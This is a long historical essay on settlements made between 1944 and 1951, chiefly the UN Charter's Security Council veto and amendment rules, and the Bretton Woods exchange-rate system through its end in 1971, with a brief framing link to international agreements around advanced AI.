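# Postwar settlements made within months that persisted for decades

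## What was settled between 1944 and 1951, and how quickly

Between 1944 and 1951 the governments that won the Second World War fixed a large part of the international order that still exists. They wrote the Charter of the United Nations and founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They divided Germany and Korea and moved Poland's frontier westward, and Britain partitioned India as it withdrew. They also defined the crimes for which Germany's leaders would be tried, gave Japan a constitution and made peace with it in 1951. Officials worked on some of these decisions for years and made others overnight. They expected several to be temporary, but some of those outlasted everyone involved.

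Historians usually treat these decisions one at a time, but research on artificial intelligence offers a newer reason to compare them. Many people expect the transition to advanced AI to produce some kind of international agreement. *Research note on the UN Charter*, written by van der Merwe and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the founding of the United Nations for evidence of how such agreements come about.

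### The position in 1945

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945 and Japan on 2 September. The main victors were the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. China and, after its liberation, France were also recognised as great powers. By that summer Soviet troops held eastern Germany, Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and American, British and French troops held western Germany. In August Soviet forces entered Manchuria and northern Korea. American forces occupied Japan until 1952.

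Authority had broken down unevenly across these territories. Germany had no government. Under the US State Department's *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference* (1945), the record of the Allied summit at Potsdam, the American, British, Soviet and French commanders each held supreme authority in their own zone and acted jointly on matters affecting the whole country. Korea had spent thirty-five years under Japanese rule (Park, 1981) and had no government of its own ready to take over. When American troops occupied its capital on 9 September, their commander announced that Japanese officials would stay at their posts for the time being. The announcement was so badly received that Washington drafted a public statement about it, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman*. Japan kept its emperor, cabinet and parliament,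 under the orders of General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander. British India also had a working administration, but it was about to leave.

Some decisions could not wait for a peace conference. When Japan offered to surrender on 10 August 1945, its troops were scattered across East Asia and the Pacific, and each unit had to know which Allied army would disarm it. Soviet troops were much closer to Korea than American troops were. In an account included in an editors' note to the US State Department's *Draft Memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Dean Rusk, then a colonel on the War Department staff and later Secretary of State, recalled the military view that "speed was the essence of the problem". Nearly two weeks after Japan's offer, MacArthur was still asking Washington what the Allies had agreed about occupying Korea. The State Department official who drafted a reply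 could find only an oral understanding that a temporary trusteeship would follow the occupation.

In India and Japan, the pressure came from deadlines. In February 1947 the British government promised to leave India by June 1948, and in early June 1947 it moved the date up to 15 August, about ten weeks away. In Japan's case, a commission of eleven Allied countries with a claim to review any new constitution was due to begin work in Washington. It first met on 26 February 1946, according to the chronology of Japan's National Diet Library, after MacArthur's staff had given the Japanese government a complete draft.

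Other decisions had no such deadline. Delegates designed the postwar monetary system in July 1944, with the war still on. The Allies agreed on the outline of the German zones that September, when their armies had only just reached the German border. The peace treaty with Japan came six years after the fighting stopped.

### Preparation, drafting and lifetime

A claim that the victors settled something "in two months" can refer to different periods. Preparation time is the months or years of planning before anyone drafts the final text or boundary line. Drafting time runs from the order to draft until the drafters fix the operative text or line. Lifetime runs from the day a term takes effect until it stops operating or someone replaces it. For terms still in force, this report counts lifetime to December 2026.

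The UN Charter shows why drafting time, preparation time and lifetime should be counted separately. The conference that drafted it met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945. The US State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor* puts the drafting at fifty-one days, which fits a start on 7 May, when substantive work began. The drafting therefore took about two months, or a little less. But Leo Pasvolsky, the American official who did most to shape the text, had started planning in 1939, and the work sped up in 1942. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, a State Department subcommittee then met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. In the autumn of 1944 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on what was in effect a first draft of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. Counted from 1942,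 the preparation took about three years, and the Charter has so far lasted eighty-one.

Preparation time also varied by government. Those that had no seat at Dumbarton Oaks had roughly six months to consider the proposals before they met in San Francisco. Japan's cabinet had nine days to consider the American draft of the country's constitution. It received the text on 13 February 1946, was told on the 18th to answer within 48 hours, and accepted on the 22nd.

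Even the date when work on a settlement began can be uncertain. Rusk dated the choice of the 38th parallel to the night of 10–11 August 1945, but warned that he was writing from memory. Lee (2013), in *The Potsdam Conference and the Role of the U.S*, compares that date with a rival theory that traces the idea of the line to 25 July. The earlier date would affect the account of who thought of the line and why, but would add only about two weeks to the preparation.

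How long an agreement lasted is harder to state when it had several parts. The 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, produced exchange-rate rules and the institutions to run them. Under the rules, each country declared a par value, a fixed exchange rate in gold or US dollars. Ghizoni, in *Creation of the Bretton Woods System*, writes that the system became fully operational only in 1958, when currencies became convertible, and ended in 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. De Vries (2016), in *IMF History 1972-78 Volumes 1, 2 and 3*, dates the collapse of par values to early 1973. The IMF and the World Bank, founded by the same delegates, still operate.

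| Arrangement | Preparation time | Drafting time | Intended duration | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | About three years from 1942, after a slow start in 1939 | About two months, April to June 1945 | No end date | In force, with few amendments |
| Bretton Woods agreements | More than two years | Three weeks, July 1944 | No end date | Par values collapsed in 1973; the IMF and World Bank continue |
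| German zones | About eight months, mostly British, from May 1943 | Eight months, January to September 1944; French zone added in 1945 | The period of occupation | Two German states from 1949, one from 1990 |
| Oder–Neisse line | At least five months, from the Yalta conference of February 1945 | About four days for the final wording, July to August 1945 | Until a peace settlement | Permanent German–Polish border, confirmed in 1990 |
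| 38th parallel | None, or about two weeks on the rival dating | One night, August 1945 | Until Japanese forces had surrendered | Gave way in 1953 to an armistice line nearby; Korea is still divided |
| Nuremberg Charter | About nine months, from autumn 1944 | Six weeks, June to August 1945 | One year, then until a signatory gave notice | Tribunal finished in 1946; its legal principles live on in later courts |
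| Japan's constitution | About four months of Japanese work, which the Americans set aside | Nine days for the American draft, about a month to an agreed outline, February to March 1946 | No end date | In force, without a single amendment |
| Radcliffe Line | About five weeks, from the partition plan of June 1947 | About five weeks, July to August 1947 | Permanent | Still the basis of India's borders with Pakistan and Bangladesh |
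| San Francisco peace treaty | About three years, from 1947 | About a year, September 1950 to September 1951 | Permanent | In force since 1952; disputes continue over territories it left undecided |

The 38th parallel in Korea and the Radcliffe Line, the border that the British lawyer Cyril Radcliffe drew between India and Pakistan, can fairly be called hurried. Both were drafted in a short time, with almost no earlier work on the lines themselves. This would still be true if Lee's rival date for Korea were correct.

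The UN Charter was settled quickly only in part. The San Francisco conference was quick for a meeting of fifty governments, and the whole process was quick for the smaller ones, but the Americans and British who wrote most of the text had been working on it for years. Similarly, the 730 delegates at Bretton Woods finished in three weeks because, as Ghizoni describes, financial experts had been meeting for more than two years to find a common approach.

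The 1951 treaty was prepared slowly. American officials began drafting versions of it in 1947, and negotiating the final text took another year. Its drafters therefore had time to consider anything it left vague.

The remaining rows are more mixed. Only the American draft of Japan's constitution resembles the Korean case. The National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft* records that staff at MacArthur's headquarters (GHQ) wrote it in absolute secrecy and with priority over all other work. Japanese officials then reworked it with the Americans for several weeks, and parliament debated it through the summer. At Potsdam, the broad idea of compensating Poland with German land was months old, but the exact line changed overnight. In the US State Department's *Proposal by the United States Delegation* of 29 July, it followed the eastern of two rivers named Neisse; in the proposal of the same title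 dated 30 July, it followed the western one. If there was any haste over the German zones, it was in the broad plan rather than the details. The Allied commission in London held its first formal meeting on 14 January 1944, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik*, and after eight months it still had not settled which of the two western zones would be American and which British.

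### Provisional arrangements, entrenchment, path dependence and lock-in

The last two columns of the table often don't match. Exchange-rate rules with no end date lasted less than thirty years, and a frontier meant to be provisional until a peace settlement is now permanent. Four terms help describe how this happens.

A provisional arrangement is one whose own terms, not just people's expectations, limit it to the period before some later decision. At Potsdam, the American, Soviet and British leaders placed the German lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers under Polish administration "pending the final determination" of the frontier, which they left to the peace settlement. The *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (German History in Documents and Images, 1990) confirmed the border forty-five years later, and the *Treaty between the Federal Republic of Germany and the Republic of Poland* (United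 Nations, 1990) did so again two months after that.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring the consent of those it favours. MacArthur's staff tried an extreme version in their draft constitution for Japan, which included a clause barring any future amendment from limiting or cancelling the freedoms the constitution guaranteed. The clause had divided the drafters, and MacArthur ordered them to remove it, as the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003) recounts. Japan's constitution permits amendment but has never been amended, so entrenchment does not explain everything that has stayed the same. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by early 2027, but the outcome is uncertain, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

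Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices, sometimes very small ones, that could have gone otherwise. During the war, British officials quartered the first American troops in Northern Ireland, and later arrivals spread into the west of England, close to the Atlantic ports. The Americans were therefore to the right of the British when the Allies planned their invasion of France, and an advance from those positions would take the Americans into southern Germany and the British into the north. General Frederick Morgan, who led the early planning, later suspected that the position of the western occupation zones went back to some official in a quartering office, and he doubted that anyone had realised at the time what would follow.

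A lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The UN Charter's entry into force on 24 October 1945 was one, and France's seat on the Security Council is the simplest illustration. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think France could easily have not become a permanent member. Churchill wanted a second European power on the Council as a counterweight to the Americans, and the French needed persuading. The great powers could have left France out while the Charter was still a draft, but once it was in force, they could not amend it to remove France's seat without French consent.

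## The Security Council veto and the rule that protects it

France's seat rests on two provisions of the UN Charter. Article 27 lets any permanent member block almost any decision of the Security Council, and Article 108 lets any permanent member block changes to the Charter, including to Article 27. Most of the argument in 1944 and 1945 was about the veto over decisions, but the arrangement would probably not have lasted this long without the veto over amendments.

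### How the great powers agreed on a veto

According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, the 29 December 1943 draft by Leo Pasvolsky's group at the State Department provided for a general assembly, a secretariat, a court and a small executive council in which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would each have a veto. The details were not yet firm. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James 2023) describes the memorandum that Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent to Roosevelt that day. For disputes and the use of force, it offered a choice between a three-quarters majority and the agreement of all four permanent members. Under either rule, a country involved in a dispute would have to abstain from voting on it.

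The abstention rule caused most of the trouble. James argues that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto and disagreed only about whether a permanent member could use it in its own case. This contradicts a common account in which Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Americans. American, British and Chinese officials thought a permanent member should have to abstain in such cases. The Soviet government insisted that it should be able to use the veto, and had good reason to, because it expected to have no friends on the Council. The Americans and British expected to have some, so they could safely sit out a vote.

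The talks at Dumbarton Oaks took place in two rounds, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not negotiate alongside China. On 13 September 1944 the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, rejected a compromise that officials from the three first-round governments had worked out. The published proposals said only that voting in the Council was still under consideration. Stalin refused again in a letter to Roosevelt in December. Roosevelt by then had doubts too. In January 1945 he told officials he worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council while the United States had no vote.

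At Yalta in February, Churchill came round to the Soviet view on the first evening, over the objections of his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. Eden expected the British public to oppose such a rule, according to the minutes cited in *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* (Pérez Gil, 2026). The three governments then agreed on what became known as the Yalta formula. A party to a dispute would have to abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could vote, and use its veto, once the Council turned to sanctions or force.

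### The smaller states' challenge at San Francisco

Many of the governments that arrived in San Francisco in April 1945 disliked the formula. Some said that it violated the equality of sovereign states. Others feared that naming the permanent members in the Charter would stop the organisation from adapting as power shifted. Their most effective speaker was Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister. He accepted that the great powers might need a veto over the use of force, since they would do most of the fighting, but he objected to a veto over conciliation. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, explains that one great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from trying to settle it, even if the other ten members and both parties wanted it to. The cable lists fourteen other countries that supported the Australian view. Only five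 spoke in favour of the four sponsoring powers' position, while France and South Africa said they would accept the formula for the sake of great-power unity.

A subcommittee sent the sponsors a questionnaire of more than twenty questions, based on an Australian draft, asking what the veto covered. The sponsors did not agree among themselves. On 1 June the Soviet Union answered that the Council could not even discuss a dispute without the consent of every permanent member. The Americans would not accept this. President Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow mainly to talk about Poland, raised the disagreement with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin asked his foreign minister in Russian what the issue was, called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

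The sponsors then issued a joint statement, which France later supported. They argued that no permanent member could be expected to take on the duty of keeping the peace because of decisions it had not agreed to. They added that the veto would also apply to any vote on whether a question was procedural, and so exempt from the veto. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that Senator Tom Connally proposed to present the statement without answering the questionnaire in detail, and to tell the small powers that the United States would join only if they adopted the wording. He later tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates to make that point.

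Australia's amendment to free conciliation from the veto lost by 20 votes to 10. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, reported that fifteen delegations abstained, including Belgium, Canada and India, which had backed the Australian argument, and that five were absent. So only 20 of the 50 delegations voted to keep the veto over conciliation. The committee then approved the whole voting formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. James dates that vote to 20 June and names Colombia and Cuba as the two opponents. The smaller states seem to have given in because they believed Connally's threat, and there is little sign that the sponsors persuaded them.

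### Whether the veto could have been avoided

James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their reach could all have been different. For a time Roosevelt wanted Brazil as a sixth permanent member, and France signalled before the conference that it would not take a seat, which would have left four permanent members. Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider some kind of veto close to inevitable. The US Congress required one, and the Senate had already kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The Soviet Union would have demanded whatever the Americans had. The sponsors could also reject any amendment that smaller countries proposed to their draft.

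The two accounts are closer than James's title suggests. James concedes that the United Nations could not have existed unless at least the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had vetoes, which suggests that a Council without a veto was never a real option.

How far the veto had to reach is more debatable. If the abstention rule had covered force as well as conciliation, a permanent member that started a war could not have vetoed action against itself. Officials of three of the four powers wanted this in 1944. But Stalin refused it at every stage, and American politicians liked the wider veto once they saw what it would do for them. The right to discuss a dispute without anyone's consent could probably have been left out more easily, since the Soviet Union had rejected it only five days before Stalin conceded it in a single conversation.

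France's seat depended even more on circumstance. James gives two British motives besides Churchill's wish to balance the Americans. France would be a counterweight to the Soviet Union on the continent, and it would be a second colonial empire on the Council. The French were thinking of their own colonies, and one diplomat cabled Paris that a veto could keep the Council from meddling in French affairs. When France decided to join the veto holders, the smaller states' campaign lost a possible leader and weakened.

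It is harder to find much effect on the Council's later decisions. France has cast eighteen vetoes. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, counts ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia that France, Britain and the United States vetoed together between 1974 and 1981. All ten would have failed without France's veto.

### How Articles 27, 108 and 109 work

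Under Article 27, the Council decides procedural matters by the votes of any nine of its fifteen members. Every other decision also takes nine votes, but under Article 27(3) they must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". One permanent member can therefore defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support. Under the exception agreed at Yalta, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully.

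A permanent member needs its veto only when a draft would otherwise get the nine votes required to pass. In October 2026, a Russian draft on Western Sahara got three votes, with eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need to veto it (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

Amending the Charter under Article 108 takes two steps. First, two-thirds of all members, or 129 of 193, must adopt the amendment in the General Assembly, where no member has a veto. Then two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. A single permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it, even if the other 192 countries do. Other members can block an amendment only if at least 65 of them withhold support, and once it takes effect it binds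 every member, including those that opposed it.

Article 108 sets no deadline for ratification, so a permanent member can block an amendment without refusing it, by leaving it unratified indefinitely. This is a very strong form of entrenchment. Evatt warned in the same June cable that the great powers would have a veto "in perpetuity".

Article 109, which allows for a conference to review the whole Charter, was a concession to the critics. At first the sponsors wanted to require a three-quarters vote of the Assembly to call one, but by 8 June the American delegation was willing to accept two-thirds and did not much mind setting a date. It could make these concessions because, as Senator Arthur Vandenberg pointed out at that day's meeting, the United States would be able to veto any amendment it found unacceptable. The veto would also cover amendments proposed by a review conference.

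The conference to review the Charter never met. Under Article 109(3), if it had not been held by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could call it, without a veto. A majority of the Assembly is now 97 countries. In December 1963 the Assembly was still receiving reports from the committee in charge of the arrangements, according to the United Nations list of that session's resolutions. In *The San Francisco Promise is the promise of UN Reform*, Sharei still wants the conference to take place, and argues that permanent members have tended to give way to the majority once ratification begins, whatever their formal powers. The enlargement of the Council is the best test of this argument.

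### The enlargement of 1965

By 1963 more than half of the UN's members were in Africa and Asia, but the Council still had eleven seats, as it had in 1945. African and Asian governments proposed adding four elected seats, for a total of fifteen members, and raising the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Five of the ten elected seats would go to Africa and Asia. A committee approved the plan on 16 December without the support of any permanent member.

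The UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) records the next day's debate. The Soviet delegate called the existing distribution of seats unjust, but said nobody could lawfully amend the Charter while the Communist government in Beijing was shut out of China's seat. The French delegate asked for a delay until everyone agreed. Albania's delegate then read out a Chinese report denying that Beijing opposed enlargement, which made the Soviet position awkward. The Ethiopian delegate said the African states had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted to vote.

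The UN General Assembly adopted the amendment by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions (*Question of equitable representation on the Security Council*, 1964). Among the permanent members, only the Republic of China, by then based in Taiwan, voted in favour. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, and it came into force on 31 August 1965.

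The permanent members probably agreed to the amendment because it left their vetoes intact and refusing would have alienated the new African and Asian governments, whose support both sides in the Cold War wanted. The Soviet Union had said publicly that these countries deserved more seats, so it would have found it hard to be the one that denied them. The elected members did gain some power as a group. The five permanent members now needed the votes of four elected members to pass a decision, up from two, and any seven elected members could defeat a draft by withholding their votes.

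So Sharei's argument holds for seats without a veto. It has never been tested on the harder case of an amendment that would limit the veto or give it to more countries, and Security Council Report considers one unlikely any time soon. All five amendments to date took effect between 1965 and 1973, and all adjusted the Charter to a larger membership.

### Change without amendment

Governments have changed more by interpreting the Charter than by amending it. The clearest case is the phrase "concurring votes" in Article 27(3). On a natural reading, a permanent member that abstains has not concurred, and at least one commentator in 1946 assumed that an abstention would defeat a draft. Yet permanent members soon began to abstain on drafts they disliked but did not want to block, and the Council treated those drafts as adopted. A United Nations survey of the Council's practice lists a number of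 cases. In 1971 the International Court of Justice described it as generally accepted that an abstention does not block a draft.

A permanent member's absence also came not to block a resolution. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began to boycott the Council because the Communist government did not have China's seat. The Council passed resolutions on the Korean War that June and July while the Soviet delegate was absent. He returned in August and started using the veto again.

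China's seat passed to the government in Beijing on 25 October 1971, when a General Assembly resolution recognised it as China's representative. In December 1991 Russia declared itself the successor of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet representative changed the country name on the desk. Pérez Gil writes that nobody objected at the time, though James notes that Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine have reopened the question. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members. In both cases, governments avoided amending the Charter under Article 108 by treating the change as a question of who represented an existing member.

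The Charter's drafters expected the UN to have forces at its disposal, directed by the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members through a Military Staff Committee. Cold War divisions prevented this, and the committee was effectively defunct by 1948. The veto remained, although the plan had helped to justify it. Evatt had accepted a veto over the use of force because the great powers would carry the burden of any fighting.

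The Assembly took over some of the Council's work. Its 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure allows it to recommend military and economic measures when a veto has blocked the Council. In 1956 it set up an emergency force after the attack on Egypt. The Soviet Union called the force illegal, arguing that only the Council could create one, and refused to pay for it. The Assembly continued to fund it.

The newest change, made in April 2022, requires the Assembly to meet and debate any veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. When Russia and China blocked an American draft on Iran in September 2026, the Assembly held the debate on the tenth working day, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China's delegate defended the veto and other delegates criticised it, but the veto stood.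 The debates have not obviously made vetoes rarer. Members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986.

### The case for the veto and the charge of paralysis

Pérez Gil makes the strongest claim for the veto, that it has prevented war between the great powers for eighty-one years and that removing it would start one. The peace is real, but the veto's effect on it is hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons, which arrived in the same summer and which Pérez Gil also credits with keeping the peace. A more modest defence is that the veto gives powerful countries a reason to stay in the UN. No permanent member has ever left, and the Soviet Union's return to the Council in 1950 illustrates the incentive, since its absence had prevented it from blocking the Korean resolutions.

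Critics reply that the Council cannot act when it matters most. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria, ten of them together with China. The United States did not cast its first veto until 1970 but has since cast more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. The totals also leave out drafts that nobody puts to a vote because a veto is certain.

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two more from private meetings because no official record names the members that cast them. At least three vetoes have followed, bringing the total to at least 323. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, reported that Russia and China each vetoed the draft on Iran on 17 September, when it had eleven votes in favour. Russia cast another veto on 30 October.

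| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Of these, since 1990 | Known vetoes, September–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 | 2 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 | 1 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How often the permanent members use the veto depends heavily on their relations with one another. Under the same rule, they vetoed ten drafts in the 1990s and thirty-seven between 2015 and 2024. That weakens the case for blaming the Council's paralysis on Article 27 alone, although the rule does let one permanent member block a draft that every other member supports.

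In October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and ended the peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, then failed for lack of votes. The mission's mandate expired the next day, after thirty-five years, even though both drafts would have continued it at least until April.

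## Bretton Woods: exchange-rate rules that failed and institutions that survived

The Security Council veto outlasted the planned UN force that had helped to justify it. By contrast, the central Bretton Woods rule of fixed exchange rates failed, while the IMF, set up to supervise it, survived. The haste of the conference is a poor explanation for the failure, because British and American officials had largely agreed on the exchange-rate rules before the delegates of forty-four countries arrived.

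### The Keynes and White plans

In the 1930s, governments had devalued their currencies against one another and restricted payments abroad. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led Britain's planning, and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury both wanted international institutions to prevent a repeat. They disagreed about who should have to adjust when one country kept importing more than it exported.

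Keynes proposed a world central bank with its own currency, the bancor, through which countries would settle their balances. The bank would charge countries with large surpluses as well as those with large deficits, giving both a reason to reduce their imbalances. White proposed a fund that would lend to members in difficulty but would not charge creditor countries. Conway's *Seeing the Woods for the Trees* links Keynes's design to the United States having replaced Britain as a great creditor. White also wanted tighter terms for borrowers than Keynes did, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods*.

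White's plan prevailed in outline because the United States would supply most of the currency that other countries wanted to borrow. The final text put little pressure on creditors. The IMF could declare a currency scarce, which would allow members to restrict dealings in it, but it never did.

The two governments also disagreed about how much judgement the IMF should exercise. Goldenweiser (1944) reports in *Issues at Bretton Woods*, a confidential record written for the Federal Reserve a week after the conference, that the British wanted a largely automatic fund and the Americans wanted one that used its discretion. The delegates compromised clause by clause and gave the IMF more discretion than had once seemed likely, which mattered a great deal after 1973.

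### Three weeks at the Mount Washington Hotel

White and Keynes had drafts by 1941, and their governments published rival plans in 1943 and a joint statement in April 1944. A smaller group met in Atlantic City that June to prepare for the conference. A Cato Institute preface to the conference transcripts compares the proceedings to a river approaching a well-defined delta. Conway describes a much less calm conference, at which delegates worked themselves to exhaustion, a Chicago banker burst into tears during a session, and the hotel's owners insisted that everyone leave by 24 July because new guests were coming.

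Both descriptions can be right, because the main points were much more firmly settled than the details. On changes in exchange rates, Goldenweiser found the outcome not materially different from the joint statement. The British won softer language, so that a country that changed its rate without approval would be in disagreement with the IMF rather than in violation of an obligation. It could still eventually be expelled.

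A late change to the draft's standard of value, from "gold and convertible exchange" to "gold and US dollars", has caused a long argument. Benn Steil, a historian of the conference, attributes the change to White. In Brunswick Group's *Winning the argument losing the deal*, Steil notes that White never raised the dollar's role in meetings of the American delegation, and infers that he meant to handle it quietly through chosen subordinates.

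Conway takes the same silence as a sign that there was no such plan. An Indian delegate asked what "convertible exchange" meant, and a British delegate, Dennis Robertson, proposed naming the dollar instead. India wanted to convert its large sterling claims on Britain into dollars, and Robertson feared that the original phrase would help it do so. He pressed for the change again in the late-night drafting committee and in the full commission the next morning. Conway's version seems more likely, since it explains Robertson's persistence and does not require White to have deceived his closest colleagues. The wording probably made little difference to the dollar's importance, because no other major currency was freely convertible in 1944.

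Few delegates can have known exactly what they were signing. Keynes later wrote that they all had to sign before they could read a clean copy of the whole text. In a confidential Soviet account quoted by Conway, White pushed one clause through so fast that most delegations present did not grasp its substance. According to the World Bank's *Bretton Woods Monetary Conference*, the delegates signed the Final Act on 22 July with many decisions still to be made.

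The delegates' signatures did not bind their governments. Ministers and parliaments had seventeen months to review the agreement before it came into force on 27 December 1945. The Soviet Union never joined, despite the concessions it had won.

### How par values worked

Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), members set their par values against gold, or against the US dollar at its gold weight of 1 July 1944, which made an ounce of gold worth $35. Any two currencies with par values therefore had a fixed rate against each other.

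Governments had to keep market rates for immediate delivery within 1 per cent of par value. From 1949 to 1967, for example, the pound's par value was $2.80, so its lower limit was about $2.77. If traders sold enough pounds to push the price towards that limit, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its dollar reserves. It could borrow more dollars from the IMF for a time. If the selling continued, Britain had to cut its spending on imports or devalue.

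A member could meet its exchange-rate obligation by freely buying and selling gold for international settlements, and only the United States took this option on a large scale. It sold gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce and left them to manage their currencies against the dollar. This arrangement made it hard for the United States to devalue, because *n* currencies have only *n* − 1 independent exchange rates, and the other members set those.

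A member could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". The IMF could not object if the total change from the original par value was 10 per cent or less. For a further 10 per cent, the IMF could object but had to reply within 72 hours if the member asked. For larger changes, it could take longer. It still had to agree if it was satisfied that the disequilibrium was fundamental, whatever it thought of the country's social or political policies. A country that went ahead despite an objection could lose access to IMF loans and eventually its membership.

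The Articles never defined fundamental disequilibrium. This gave governments some freedom, but also a reason to delay, because a minister who admitted that a devaluation might be justified would prompt people to sell the currency before it happened. Speculators who sold a weak currency made a large profit if it was devalued and lost at most a small margin if it held. In practice, the adjustable rates of 1944 became nearly fixed among the main currencies, with a few large changes during crises.

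The system was not fully in use until 1958 because a transitional clause let members keep wartime restrictions on payments. These restrictions made par values easier to defend. Most of western Europe lifted them in December 1958, and the system then ran as planned for less than thirteen years.

### The Triffin dilemma

The economist Robert Triffin identified the system's central weakness at about the time it began to work fully. As world trade grew, central banks wanted larger reserves than gold mines could supply at the fixed price, so they held more dollars. The United States provided these dollars by paying out more abroad than it took in. Every dollar a foreign central bank held was also a claim on American gold.

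Let *G* be the value of the US gold stock at $35 an ounce and *L* the dollar claims that foreign central banks can present for gold. While *L* is smaller than *G*, the United States can pay everyone, so nobody needs to hurry. As foreign reserves grow, *L* rises, while *G* stays level or falls as some holders convert. Once *L* exceeds *G*, only the first *G* dollars presented can be exchanged at the old price. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the holders of the other 30 are left with dollars no longer backed by gold.

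Each holder then has a reason to convert before the others. The United States could stop *L* from rising only by ending its payments deficits, which would leave other countries short of reserves and might curtail trade. But if it kept running deficits, it would undermine confidence in its promise to pay.

| End of year | US gold stock | All foreigners' liquid dollar claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | About $23 billion | Less than $10 billion |
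| 1960 | About $18 billion | About $21 billion |
| 1971 | About $10 billion | More than $60 billion |

These totals include dollars held by private holders, who could not ask the US Treasury for gold but could sell their dollars to a central bank that could. Official claims alone, the *L* of the derivation, were about $11 billion in 1960, still well below the gold stock. They passed it around 1964 and reached roughly $50 billion by the end of 1971.

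An excess of claims over gold makes a run possible but does not by itself cause one. Because dollars earned interest and gold did not, a central bank did better to keep its dollars if it expected others to keep theirs. Garber finds it unclear why the accumulation of foreign dollar claims was a problem. An ordinary bank never keeps enough cash to repay every depositor either, but it usually has a central bank that can create more cash, whereas nobody could create gold for the United States.

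There were two ways to ease the pressure. One was to raise the gold price, which would have increased *G* in dollar terms. The Articles allowed all members to change their par values together if the largest members agreed, but American governments resisted this because it would have rewarded countries that had demanded gold and penalized those that had kept their dollars. The other was to create another reserve asset. Members created the special drawing right in 1969 but first issued it in 1970, too late to relieve much of the pressure.

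### From the gold pool to floating rates

In October 1960 the price of gold on the London market briefly reached $40 an ounce. Central banks that could buy gold from the US Treasury at $35 were tempted to resell it in London at a profit. From 1961 the United States and seven European countries ran a gold pool, selling gold from their reserves in London when the price rose and sharing the cost.

The pool worked while private demand for gold was moderate. France stopped contributing in 1967, and Britain's devaluation that November led buyers to expect that the dollar would be next. Its members lost large amounts of gold in the following months, and in March 1968 they replaced the pool with a two-tier market, in which central banks still dealt with one another at $35 an ounce and private traders set their own price.

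This stopped private buyers from draining official reserves, but it did not reduce the claims of foreign central banks. Convertibility now depended on those banks not asking for much gold. West Germany, which relied on American troops for its defence, had promised in 1967 not to convert its dollars. Others knew that a large request might end convertibility for everyone.

By 1971 the Bundesbank had to buy dollars with newly created marks to hold the mark down, which threatened to raise prices in West Germany. In May the government let the mark float. On the weekend of 13 to 15 August, President Nixon met his economic advisers at Camp David. They agreed to freeze wages and prices, impose a 10 per cent surcharge on imports and close the "gold window", through which the US Treasury sold gold to foreign governments.

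Nixon said he had ordered the Treasury Secretary to "suspend temporarily the convertibility of the dollar into gold". According to *The end of Bretton Woods*, the officials at Camp David neither intended nor expected to end the exchange-rate system. The surcharge suggests that they wanted to force other countries to raise the value of their currencies.

In an emergency, the Articles allowed the IMF's executive directors to suspend the exchange-rate obligations for 120 days by a unanimous vote, and its governors to extend the suspension by up to 240 days. Nixon acted without using this procedure, and the suspension he called temporary has now lasted fifty-five years.

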